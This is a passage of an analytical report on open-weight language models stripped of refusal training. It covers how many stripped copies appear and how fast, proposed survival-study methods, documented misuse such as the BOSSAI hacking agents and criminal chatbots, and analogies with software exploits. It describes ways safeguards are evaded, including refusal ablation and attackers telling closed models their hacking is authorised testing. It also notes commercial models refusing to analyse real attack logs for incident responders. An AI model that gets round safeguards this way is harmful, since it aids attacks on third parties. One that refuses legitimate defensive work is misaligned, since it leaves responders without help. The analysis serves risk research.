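New programs of this kind rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth doesn't follow the growth in stripped models. It sped up in the middle of 2025, before the stripping tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to software that made models easy to install and run at home. Thirty percent of the programs used one family of stripped models, which that software offered by default. Developers seem to have preferred a convenient older model to a new one, so the first stripped copy of a new release may have little immediate effect on what they build.

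### How far to trust the counts

The main weakness of the 10a Labs study is that a single AI model, GPT-5, did the sorting in one pass. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the number of errors is unknown. If GPT-5 misclassified some repackaged models as originals, for example, the true number of originals would be lower and the number of copies per original higher.

The study covers only two platforms, leaving out ModelScope, a Chinese site that also hosts models, as well as private collections and files shared directly between people. Its last quarter has only about 2.3 months of data, so totals for that quarter aren't comparable with earlier ones, although monthly rates are less affected. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the study probably missed some programs described in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

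The counts also rely on the models' page descriptions, as 10a Labs did not run the models. Its 3,471 originals are models that somebody posted as stripped, and an unknown share of them may work badly.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) collected 8,608 models from Hugging Face up to September 2025 and tested 20 modified ones on unsafe requests, with five unmodified models for comparison. In the first version of the paper, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The peer-reviewed version, published a month later, gives 80.0% and 19.2%. Both versions support the main result that most of the modified models behave as labelled.

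Some modified models refused far more often than others, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points in the first version. Compliance had no clear relation to size, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. The averages may have been pushed up or down because Sokhansanj counted vague answers as compliance, used another AI model as the judge, and didn't match each stripped model with its own original. One of the five unmodified models already complied with 41% of the requests.

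The two totals, 8,608 and 12,360, measure different things. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which must have brought in models made for fiction rather than for removing refusals. Sokhansanj also didn't separate originals from copies. One account that repackages other people's models supplied 18.5% of the collection and is also the largest repackager in 10a Labs' data.

The studies also differ on how much repackaging matters. 10a Labs argues that a model isn't really available to developers until someone has compressed it and posted copies elsewhere. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up 47.5% of the models with usable records but only 10.1% of their downloads, which seems to suggest that most copies sit unused. However, the same paper attributes 21.5% of all downloads to the big repackaging account, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% figure. The most likely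 reason is that models with no compression label were counted as full-precision. Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of users, because one person may download a model many times and a single download can serve many people.

### Releases that nobody reports on

EnGenious writes that someone always publishes a stripped version of a strong open-weight model, usually within a week. The cases in the table fit that description, but they would fit it even if most models took months, because quick removals get reported and models that nobody has stripped never enter the table.

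The people reporting the times also benefit when the times are short. The programmer behind the Gemma 4 claim made the tool, the startup sells stripped models, and EnGenious sells audits that guard against them. These interests don't make the dates wrong, and a public launch is hard to fake, but they do mean that fewer people have looked for slow cases.

Large models are probably underrepresented. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the models have between three and eight billion parameters, and Sokhansanj found a sharp peak at about eight billion, a size that suits a good home graphics card. Willison thought a pair of computers costing $10,000 each would be one way to run a Moonshot model of about a trillion parameters at home. Few hobbyists would spend that much on a model they only want to alter and give away.

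Unpopular models may also go longer before anyone strips them. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Kimi K2, had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 at the same age and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Having fewer users means fewer people who might strip the model and less reward for doing so. The families that people strip most, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are also among the most widely used.

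Failed attempts are occasionally reported. In *Kimi-K2.5 Abliteration Research*, a hobbyist describes trying refusal ablation on Kimi K2.5. The model kept refusing, even though two separate methods had largely agreed on which internal signal to suppress. The hobbyist attributes this to the model's design, in which only some of its many specialised parts, called experts, process each piece of text. Refusal might then depend partly on which experts the model selects. That can't be the whole reason, because Kimi K2 has the same kind of design and the hobbyist reports that someone had stripped it successfully. K2.5 may also have had better refusal training, or the hobbyist may have made a mistake. One failed ablation attempt also doesn't show that fine-tuning would have failed.

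How much a model's size delays the removal of its safeguards probably depends on who wants the stripped copy. A hobbyist may give up on a model that needs a rack of processors, but a company that expects to sell access to the stripped model can rent the processors, as the GLM-5.3 case suggests. The lag matters most for the most capable open-weight models, but these tend to be very large, and very large models have the fewest reliable dates for when stripped copies appeared.

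### What a proper survival study would need

Medical researchers have a standard method for handling cases in which the event hasn't happened yet. They follow patients from a fixed starting point and count anyone still alive at the end as having survived at least that long. Qualys's patch survival curves work on a similar principle, and the method would suit model releases too.

The usual estimate of the share not yet stripped at time t is

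S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product runs over every time up to t at which someone posted a model's first stripped copy. At each of those times, dᵢ is the number of models that got their first copy, and nᵢ is the number that were still under observation and had no copy just before.

Suppose researchers follow ten releases. Five get a stripped copy, after 0.1, 1, 1, 6 and 20 days. The other five have none when the researchers stop watching, after 5, 30, 30, 90 and 90 days. The median for the five stripped models is one day, the sort of figure news reports produce. The formula gives a surviving share of 70% after day 1, 58% after day 6 and 47% after day 20, so the median for all ten is 20 days.

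The hardest part would be choosing the releases fairly. Before looking for stripped copies, researchers would need to list every open-weight model that met some rule, such as having refusal training and at least a certain number of parameters. 10a Labs' data can't supply this list, because it includes only models that someone has stripped or claimed to have stripped. The publication dates it records could supply many of the end points.

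Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, call large-scale discovery the biggest barrier to studying stripped models. Keyword searches miss copies that aren't advertised as stripped, so the researchers traced connections between models and found about 11,000 stripped copies. The measured lag is too long if a search misses an early copy or the copy has been deleted. For example, the account that had published 936 of 10a Labs' compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A study that checked the site every day from each release onwards would miss fewer copies than one that looked back years later.

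Counting a copy that doesn't work causes the opposite error and makes the lag too short. The study should record two dates for each model, when someone first posted a copy described as stripped and when someone first posted a copy that passes a fixed test. The test could require that the copy comply with most of a set of harmful requests and lose little general ability, similar to the limit Hossain and colleagues used. Testing every copy of the largest models would be expensive, but researchers could test copies in the order they were posted and stop at the first that passes.

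A few hundred releases would be enough to estimate how the lag varies with a model's size, popularity and the strength of its original refusals, and to compare similar models from before and after November 2025. That comparison would measure how the automated tool affected speed, which the monthly totals can't do.

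## What is known about misuse of stripped models

Investigators have confirmed at least one series of break-ins in which the attacker used stripped models, and criminals sell access to services that probably run on them. It is much harder to show that a stripped model led to harm that would not have happened otherwise. A report of "AI misuse" may be evidence that someone used an AI model, that the model was a stripped open-weight one, or that it made a difference to the harm.

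Evidence that attackers use AI is plentiful. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf found more than 22,000 files that set off its detection rules for AI-related malware. Some contained traces of DeepSeek's models. But files like these are weak evidence about stripping, because a stripped model can write the same code as the original.

### Criminal services

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of criminal services built on language models. They searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, posted between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services that sold help with malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 projects with the same purposes on two public sites where people build chatbots.

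Of the 198 projects, 196 used closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, usually with a prompt meant to bypass the safeguards. The researchers identified the model behind seven of the paid services, and only one was open-weight, an altered version of Meta's Llama 2.

The services performed poorly. They produced 50 exploits for two known flaws in a telephone system, of which 22 compiled and none worked. The 83 people surveyed recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of ordinary ones. These results come from 2023 models, so they are little guide to what a stripped model can do in 2026.

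Sales figures are also weak evidence of harm. The seller of WormGPT, the best-known service, took in $28,325 in cryptocurrency in under two months. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers made the same complaint, so some of the buyers it defrauded were would-be criminals.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by some of the same researchers, focused on open-weight models without safeguards and found 32 listings involving them across three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to services like WormGPT. Buyers who follow these instructions no longer need a seller, which leaves researchers with less activity to count.

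The researchers also identified the models behind 65 web applications that advertised uncensored text. Of these applications, 52 offered at least one open-weight model without safeguards. The most common service among the 52 was sexual role-play, which 37 offered, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play application had over 14,000 active users and offered two stripped models under new names, apparently to hide where they came from. Journalists had reported that this application hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse.

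The researchers looked at 229 programs on GitHub that used such models and classed 14 (6%) as built for malicious services, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling. That share is far below the 25% in 10a Labs' later count, which used different categories.

Some of the 11,598 "uncensored" models in the study weren't stripped of safeguards, because they were never trained to refuse. These include the most downloaded, an early Mistral model with about 20 million downloads. About three-quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies, and the researchers could trace only 548 to refusal ablation.

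Outsiders often can't tell which model a criminal service uses. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a service that the security firm Sophos found on a forum on 24 August 2026. The seller claimed that its model was proprietary and had 120 billion parameters, and charged $35 to $75 a month. Sophos thought the model was probably an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen, but had low confidence in that judgement. When Sophos researchers asked for a simple program to control someone else's computer, the service supplied the code. They didn't run it, so the test doesn't show whether the code worked.

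### Reported attacks

The table separates the three claims for the best-documented cases. The last column gives the time from the model's release to the first public report of the service or attack.

| Case and first report | Open-weight model? | Stripped? | Made a difference? | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, July 2023 | Reportedly | No, it had no refusal training to remove | No good evidence | 16 months or more |
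| LAMEHUG malware, July 2025 | Yes | No sign of it | Unclear | About 8 months |
| Luciferus, September 2026 | Probably | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Four hacking groups, October 2026 | Yes, alongside closed models | No sign of it | Probably added speed | Under 10 months |
| BOSSAI, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably, to some extent | Unknown |

The strongest case comes from *BOSSAI*, which the security company Acronis published on 4 November 2026. It describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The operator used commercial models to build the system, which refused to find or exploit flaws, as did unaltered Chinese open-weight models. The operator then switched to stripped models on local hardware.

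Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical data. The attacker did not obtain data from every target. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the attacker collected data from organisations in three countries. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* reports that Taiwanese authorities have since identified three suspects, detained two of them, and are investigating whether the suspects sold ambulance data to funeral homes.

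The refusals are good evidence that the operator turned to stripped models because nothing else would help, but weaker evidence that the break-ins depended on those models. Acronis found the stripped models less effective than the commercial ones and short of computing power. The agents made frequent mistakes and skipped a military base in Honduras because they judged it out of scope. The commercial models had also asked for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis doesn't know how they would have responded to forged proof.

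Other attackers got help from closed models by lying about their purpose. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article about attacks between May and August 2026. The groups mainly used versions of Anthropic's Claude and sometimes DeepSeek's open-weight models. They often told the models that the hacking was authorised security testing. One group used two Claude models and DeepSeek V4-Pro to break into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. Nothing in the account suggests that any group used a stripped copy.

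Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, the security firm that investigated, said the groups used no new exploits. AI let them attack ordinary, preventable weaknesses faster and in greater numbers. This help came largely from closed models with their safeguards in place.

The LAMEHUG malware also didn't need a stripped model. Ukraine's computer emergency team documented it in July 2025 and attributed it to APT28, a Russian hacking group. VentureBeat calls it the first confirmed use of malware powered by a language model. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* explains that the program sent prompts to a model hosted on Hugging Face to get commands for exploring the victim's computer and collecting files. The model was an ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, released in November 2024. Programmers request commands like these every day, so refusal training would be unlikely to block such requests.

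Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, writes that WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J. GPT-J was on Hugging Face by March 2022, 16 months before WormGPT appeared. WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware, which would have added knowledge rather than removed refusals.

The words "open source" in a headline are even weaker evidence that a model's safeguards were removed. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, from August 2026, describes an attack that used eight AI models and calls it fully open source. The attackers therefore probably used open-weight models, but they may not have needed to remove any safeguards, because some open-weight models help with hacking unaltered, as AISI found with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

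### Abusive images

Open image models have a longer record of misuse than stripped language models. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. In July 2023, about 11 months later, the Internet Watch Foundation announced that it had confirmed AI-made images of child sexual abuse for the first time. The foundation is a British charity that takes reports of such material and works to have it removed. That October it published a longer report on offenders who used openly available models such as Stable Diffusion, which they could run offline.

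Stable Diffusion had no refusal training. Its main safeguard was a separate filter that checked finished pictures, and anyone running the model privately could leave it out, so the 11 months don't measure how long it took to remove a safeguard.

It is easier to show that an image model contributed to harm than that a language model did, because an abusive image is itself the harm, while a phishing email or a piece of code is only one step towards a crime. Offenders could make fake images before 2022, but each one took more skill or time. Bengio and colleagues describe sexual imagery made without consent as a well-documented misuse of AI, but find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

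### Terrorism

In July 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI models. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Each test was a single request with no follow-up, so a persistent user would probably have got more help from the models.

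Two of the models were stripped copies that outsiders had made and posted publicly. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. If the responses were spread evenly, each model gave about 90, so the gap between the two stripped models is roughly ten answers. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports similar rates, with stripped versions of six models answering 96% to 100% of harmful requests. Orr's company, Alice, sells AI safety services.

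A compliant answer may still be useless. The researchers therefore had an AI agent search the web for the same information and compared the model's answer with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. About a third of all responses gave help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen of the 27 models gave such help at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and nine gave accurate, usable details. These totals cover every model in the pilot, so they don't show how much more useful the stripped ones were.

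People could also get answers without stripping a model. When the researchers changed the stated purpose of a request from harm to research but kept the technical content the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real cases. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals do not show how many cases involved open-weight models, stripped or otherwise. AI did not necessarily cause the deaths, because some attackers might have killed as many people without it.

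Direct evidence linking stripped models to terrorism is mostly anecdotal. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. Even if the claim is true, "uncensored" could mean a stripped model, a model that never had refusal training, or a website that offers either.

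### Why the recorded lags are too long

Misuse happens before anyone reports it, so each recorded lag is at least as long as the true one, provided the investigators identified the right model.

Misuse may not be reported until weeks or months after it happens. The four hacking groups attacked between May and August, and WIRED reported the attacks on 21 October, at least seven weeks and possibly more than five months later. DeepSeek V4-Pro was released in 2026, less than ten months before the report and less than eight months before the last of the attacks. The first attack with that model may have come much sooner after its release.

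Delays are probably longer when people run models on their own machines. A company that hosts a closed model can search its logs for suspicious requests and connect them to an account, but no developer has logs of what happens on a private computer. CrowdStrike could study the four groups because they had left their servers open to the internet, and Acronis also had an unusually full view of the BOSSAI operator's system. Both investigations would miss careful attackers.

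Misuse can take even longer to come to light in criminal cases. Police may not examine a suspect's computer until after an arrest, and a prosecution can reveal the model's role months or years after the crime. Cases that never lead to a charge may never become public.

If no one has reported misuse of a model, there is no upper bound on the time to its first misuse, because it may never have been misused or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. Software researchers estimate that about 1% of published flaws have known attacks. There is no similar figure for stripped models, because nobody systematically checks which of them people have used to cause harm.

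### Harm compared with what?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, which is how much they increase harm beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing technology such as web search, rather than by all the harm done with them. Suppose 100 people send scam emails written by a stripped model, and 80 of them would have sent equally effective ones with a closed model. Only the scams sent by the other 20 count as harm added by the stripped model.

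*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps in Kapoor and colleagues' method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add. An analyst specifies who might attack and how, and works out the risk and the defences that would exist without open-weight models. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual imagery, and found that most hadn't clearly assessed marginal risk.

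Older open-weight models also belong in the comparison, because a newly stripped model adds little risk if one with the same abilities is already public. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss.

Much of the evidence supports this argument. Most of the criminal projects of 2023 ran on closed models, and so did most of the work of the four hacking groups. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes five ways attackers get access to language models without paying the developer: buying a malicious model on a forum, stealing access keys, using free services, going through resellers that accept bitcoin, and taking over other people's badly protected servers.

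The main reply is that a stripped model is private, reliable and impossible to withdraw, unlike a search engine or closed model. Kapoor and colleagues accept that developers can't monitor or recall open weights, but argue that these properties need to be weighed against the alternatives and that the evidence for them is uneven.

Three of the 14 criminal services that Lin and colleagues studied stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI could not have shut them down if the sellers had run a stripped model on their own servers. In discussing Luciferus, Sophos makes the related point that a seller who relies on tricking ChatGPT or Claude loses the product when the developer blocks the trick.

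Privacy also matters to criminals, and a stripped model on a private computer has no account for a provider to close. Intezer notes that commercial providers close accounts linked to attacks and that payments leave a trail for investigators. Stolen keys avoid some of these problems, but their owners can cancel them.

The weakest argument in the reply is that stripped models are reliable. They comply almost every time, so users don't have to keep inventing cover stories. But in the BOSSAI case they were less effective than the commercial models. An attacker may get more use from a strong closed model that sometimes refuses than from a weak model that always complies.

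The disagreement about terrorism is partly over what counts as help. Some researchers think AI makes terrorists more efficient without giving them fundamentally new abilities, and point out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, simple tools. Tech Against Terrorism largely agrees, but replies that a stripped model on a private computer is also cheap and simple. It also worries about small contributions over a long conversation, such as correcting a mistake or encouraging someone who is hesitating. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counter-terrorism centre, told NPR about stripped models that responded enthusiastically to the idea of making a bomb. A test that checks only for secret technical facts would miss this kind of influence.

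Comparing stripped models with other tools is right, but the result can change even if the stripped model doesn't. If closed models become better at refusing attackers, a stripped model offers more that attackers can't get elsewhere. BOSSAI looks like an early example. If closed models remain easy to deceive, a stripped model adds less risk, at least until the closed models' developers detect the attackers and cut them off. Kapoor and colleagues' finding that the evidence was insufficient also dates from early 2024, when both kinds of model were much less capable.

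Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web search covers only one of the alternatives. A fuller experiment would give similar groups the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Each group would use a different tool: a search engine, a closed model, an older stripped model or a new stripped model. Researchers could measure how far each group got in a fixed time, counting any time lost to refusals and closed accounts.

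## Where the comparison with software holds and fails

How quickly software flaws are exploited is a fair guide to how soon someone posts the first copy of a popular model without its safeguards. The comparison is much weaker after that, because patches eventually reach most machines that run a flawed program, but nothing repairs a model that people have already downloaded.

### The intervals in one table

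| Interval | Software flaws | Open-weight models | How far to trust the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to first public exploit or stripped copy | Median of 2 days | 90 minutes to about 6 days, in four cases | Software: a large sample, but from 2020 and only for the 4% of flaws that got an exploit. Models: a few popular releases, with most times reported by people who benefit from speed |
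| Publication to first known attack or misuse | Median of 80 days in early 2026 | About 8 months, under 10 months and at least 16 months, in three cases | Software: fair for attacked flaws, though evidence often lags the attack. Models: upper limits only, with no sign of stripping in any of the three |
| Patch to first attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 | No equivalent | Weak as a typical figure, because a few very early attacks can pull the mean down |
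| Working time to produce the first version | No comparable figure | Probably minutes for small models | Good for small models in a laboratory, poor for the largest |
| Warning to repair | 65% of instances after 28 days, 91% after a year | Never, for downloaded copies | Software: good at 28 days, less certain at a year. Models: certain, since the developer cannot reach the copies |

Only the top row compares similar events for AI models and software. Even there, comparing a median with four selected cases can't show that people remove models' safeguards faster than they write exploits.

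Slower detection probably explains much of why misuse of models appears to come later than attacks on software in the second row.

### What carries over from software

In both fields, one skilled person's work can be used by everyone who copies it. A person who downloads a model with its safeguards removed doesn't need to know how to remove them, just as a person who runs a published exploit doesn't need to know how to write it. Some users don't need to download anything. 10a Labs found 110 programs that mention a link to Telegram, a messaging app, where people can use a model without safeguards by sending it a message.

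Automation has also made the first step easier in both fields. CIO Dive reports that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,500 flaws in 2025, up 16.5% in a year. AI-generated code accounted for much of the increase, and much of that code didn't work. The monthly number of new stripped models nearly quadrupled after an automated tool appeared, but nobody has tested how many of those models work. In both fields, the number of usable postings is probably lower than the total.

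The first working exploit or stripped model usually appears well before most of the harm. Exploit code has a median delay of two days, but Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that only half of the flaws that attackers ever use are first attacked within 139 days of publication. The two figures come from different samples, but the gap is large. The evidence for models is thinner. People were posting stripped models by 2023, and the first well-documented break-ins using them became public in November 2026.

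There are exceptions on both sides, such as zero-days and models that seldom refuse in the first place.

### Attackers ignore most flaws, but popular models get stripped

Cyentia examined 237,687 published flaws and found signs of exploitation for only about 6%. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives a range of 5% to 7%. These figures are several times higher than the 0.9% in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database, probably because Cyentia draws on a large network of sensors that record attempted attacks.

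*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. That percentage can make stripped models look as rare as exploited software flaws, but the total includes compressed copies, adapted versions and models that never had refusal training. The right denominator is the number of original releases that had refusal training, which nobody has counted.

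The better evidence is indirect. Hossain and colleagues weakened the safeguards of all 21 models in their main tests, and the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes those models as among the most popular. Two widely used families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, account for about three-fifths of the stripped models 10a Labs found, judging by its percentages. Someone will probably strip the safeguards from almost any popular open-weight model. The share of unpopular models that are stripped could be much lower.

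The difference arises because each software flaw needs its own exploit, while the same few methods remove refusals from many models. An exploit is worth writing only if enough valuable systems have the flaw. Plenty of people who aren't criminals want a model that never refuses, so the developer of a popular model should assume that a copy without refusals will exist within days of release.

### A safer model doesn't replace the old one

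A safer model leaves copies of the old one unchanged, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall them.

A company that runs flawed software has a reason to install the patch because it is the likely victim of an attack. But someone who downloads a model stripped of its safeguards chose it because it lacks them, and would turn off automatic updates even if developers could offer them for model weights.

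Exposure is A × (1 − C), where A is the chance that an attack is available and C is the patched share. For downloaded models, C stays at zero, and A is 1 once a working copy without safeguards is public. Exposure then stays at 1, whereas exposure to a software flaw falls as people install the patch.

To estimate how much harm could follow, the formula needs two other quantities:

E(t) = A(t) × (1 − D(t)) × U(t)

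D is the share of potential targets that are adequately protected against the harm. U is the share of the model's original advantage that attackers still can't get from another tool. If half the targets are protected and the model retains 40% of its advantage, exposure is 1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured D or U for any stripped model.

Exposure can thus fall if defenders protect the targets or the model becomes obsolete. But U usually falls because a stronger model has become available, and if people can remove that model's safeguards too, the total danger has increased.

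A model also gets cheaper to run as it ages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3, which rules out nearly all hobbyists and most criminals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about a sixth as much after five years. The number of people able to misuse Kimi K3 could therefore grow for some time even as its advantage over other tools shrinks.

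### A stripped model is a general tool

An exploit works only on systems that have the flaw it targets. Cyentia found that half of all exploited flaws were seen in attacks on no more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% were seen in attacks on more than 10%.

A model stripped of its safeguards has no such built-in limit. The programs that 10a Labs found included 257 security tools and nine malware generators, as well as chatbots and role-playing games. Developers made programs malicious through the instructions they gave the model, the tools they connected to it and the design of the interface, and didn't need to alter the model further.

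But a model does harm only by getting past other defences. A scam email has to get through a spam filter and then fool its reader. A hacking agent has to find a machine with a weakness it can use. D therefore differs for each kind of harm, and a single exposure figure for a model would be misleading.

For hacking, D depends partly on how quickly organisations install patches. According to Abbasi, organisations in Qualys's data had 184 million instances of listed flaws still open after 28 days in 2025, compared with 31 million in 2022. Part of that growth comes from longer lists and more scanning, but machines with these open flaws are the sort an AI agent could attack. Faster patching would therefore reduce the risk from stripped models without any change to the models.

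### When fast removal matters little

Someone can remove the safeguards from a small 2023 model in about a minute, but will get very little help from it with anything dangerous. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 took a company up to six days, but that case is far more worrying because the model is far more capable.

How quickly safeguards can be removed also matters little when a model rarely refuses. Commey reports AISI's estimates of the cost, at advertised prices, of running a model through 100 million tokens of a simulated network attack. The estimates were about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was by far the cheapest and also refused only occasionally, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from a version with its safeguards removed. Because these prices are for a run of fixed length, they don't show that the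 three models got equally far in the attack.

Software defenders face a similar problem and deal with it by considering several factors. Garrity notes that CISA's 2026 directive calls for patching within as little as three days, depending on whether attackers already use a flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them and whether the system is exposed to the public internet. Similarly, the time taken to remove a model's safeguards is uninformative without a measure of what the model can do and what it costs to run.

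### Why publication helps defenders more in software

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students who built and published a copy of GPT-2, objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argued that people in AI were applying these lessons too readily. It asked when publishing research does more to help people cause harm than to help others prevent it. The answer depends on whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread.

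By this test, software flaws are good candidates for disclosure. Attackers can often find a flaw on their own, so keeping it secret does little to protect users. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically.

AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and it would be hard for them to stop. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their conclusion is about AI research in general, and model weights are only one product of that research.

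Evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes software look less favourable than it did in their account. Patches spread quickly to browsers and laptops, but much more slowly to servers and network equipment. Finding flaws may also have become much faster than fixing them. Garrity reports that Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, of which 126 had become published CVEs. These figures suggest a backlog, but they don't give a repair rate, because some of the other findings may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws that vendors fixed without a CVE.

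The claim about social habits is partly right. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing fell to 6% of break-ins in 2025, which Kutscher attributes to better automated controls. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, rose to 11%. So technical defences can block some kinds of deception, and attackers then switch to kinds that are harder to filter. Mandiant's figures don't show how many of the callers used AI.

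Whether attackers would get the ability anyway has become the hardest factor to judge. Commey models it by supposing that each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a steady rate λ per year. After t years, the share still without one is

e^(−λt)

and these are the people to whom release would have given something new. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so after one year 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. For casual misusers with no other route, the share would be close to 100%. If the rates were anything like these, release would add most for casual misusers and least for sophisticated attackers. The rates are assumptions, however, and Commey lists the real ones among six important quantities that nobody has measured.

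Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have produced it. Stripped models and simple interfaces extend this zone to people with hardly any technical skill. Refusal training that experts can remove may still deter some of these people, but only until they find a stripped copy.

Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the argument, often made by developers, that withholding a model is pointless because a competitor will soon release a similar one. Their position seems right in principle, though a single developer who follows it has little control over what attackers can get.

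Open weights have also helped defenders in a way the 2020 paper gives little attention to. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to process the records because they contained real attack commands, so staff used GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is one case, and nobody has measured how often open weights help in this way.

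Their argument still holds for fraud and other harms that exploit people's trust. It is weaker for hacking, where defenders can use the same models and patch the weaknesses that attackers rely on.

### Two rival analogies

A model stripped of its safeguards also resembles a published attack toolkit such as Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for controlling computers after a break-in. Security testers buy it, and criminals use pirated copies, which nobody can recall. The program harms only organisations whose other defences fail.

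Most of the evidence on stripped models fits this pattern. People with very different aims use the same models, and for three-quarters of the programs it found, 10a Labs could not tell whether they were meant for harm. The BOSSAI operator used stripped models to get data from some targets but not others. The toolkit comparison also explains why releasing a safer model doesn't fix the old one, since a new version of a toolkit doesn't disable pirated copies of earlier versions.

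A toolkit can fall out of use even though copies remain. For five years, Mandiant saw Cobalt Strike's main component more often than any other malware. Help Net Security reports that its share of investigations fell from more than a quarter in 2021 to 2% in 2025. Help Net Security doesn't explain the decline, but it probably happened because defenders got better at spotting the component and attackers moved to other tools. A model stripped of its safeguards may be harder to spot, because it can write different code or text each time.

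Released weights can also be compared to software that no longer receives updates, such as an old operating system. In both cases, no repair will come and the danger can last for years. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago.

However, the owner of unsupported software is usually the one at risk and can remove the danger by replacing it. The same is true of a shop that runs its customer-service chatbot on an old open-weight model. If someone finds a new way to trick the chatbot, the shop can switch to a safer model, so the later release works like a patch. The comparison fails when someone keeps a model with its safeguards removed in order to misuse it, because the danger is to other people.

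The toolkit is therefore the best of the three analogies for how stripped models cause harm. It is less clear which one best predicts how long they stay in use. If people abandon a stripped model once a stronger one appears, its history will look like Cobalt Strike's. However, developers' preference for convenient older models suggests that people may keep using it. Monthly downloads for individual models would help settle this, but *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives only an average of 15,461 downloads per model.

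## How much time staged release can buy

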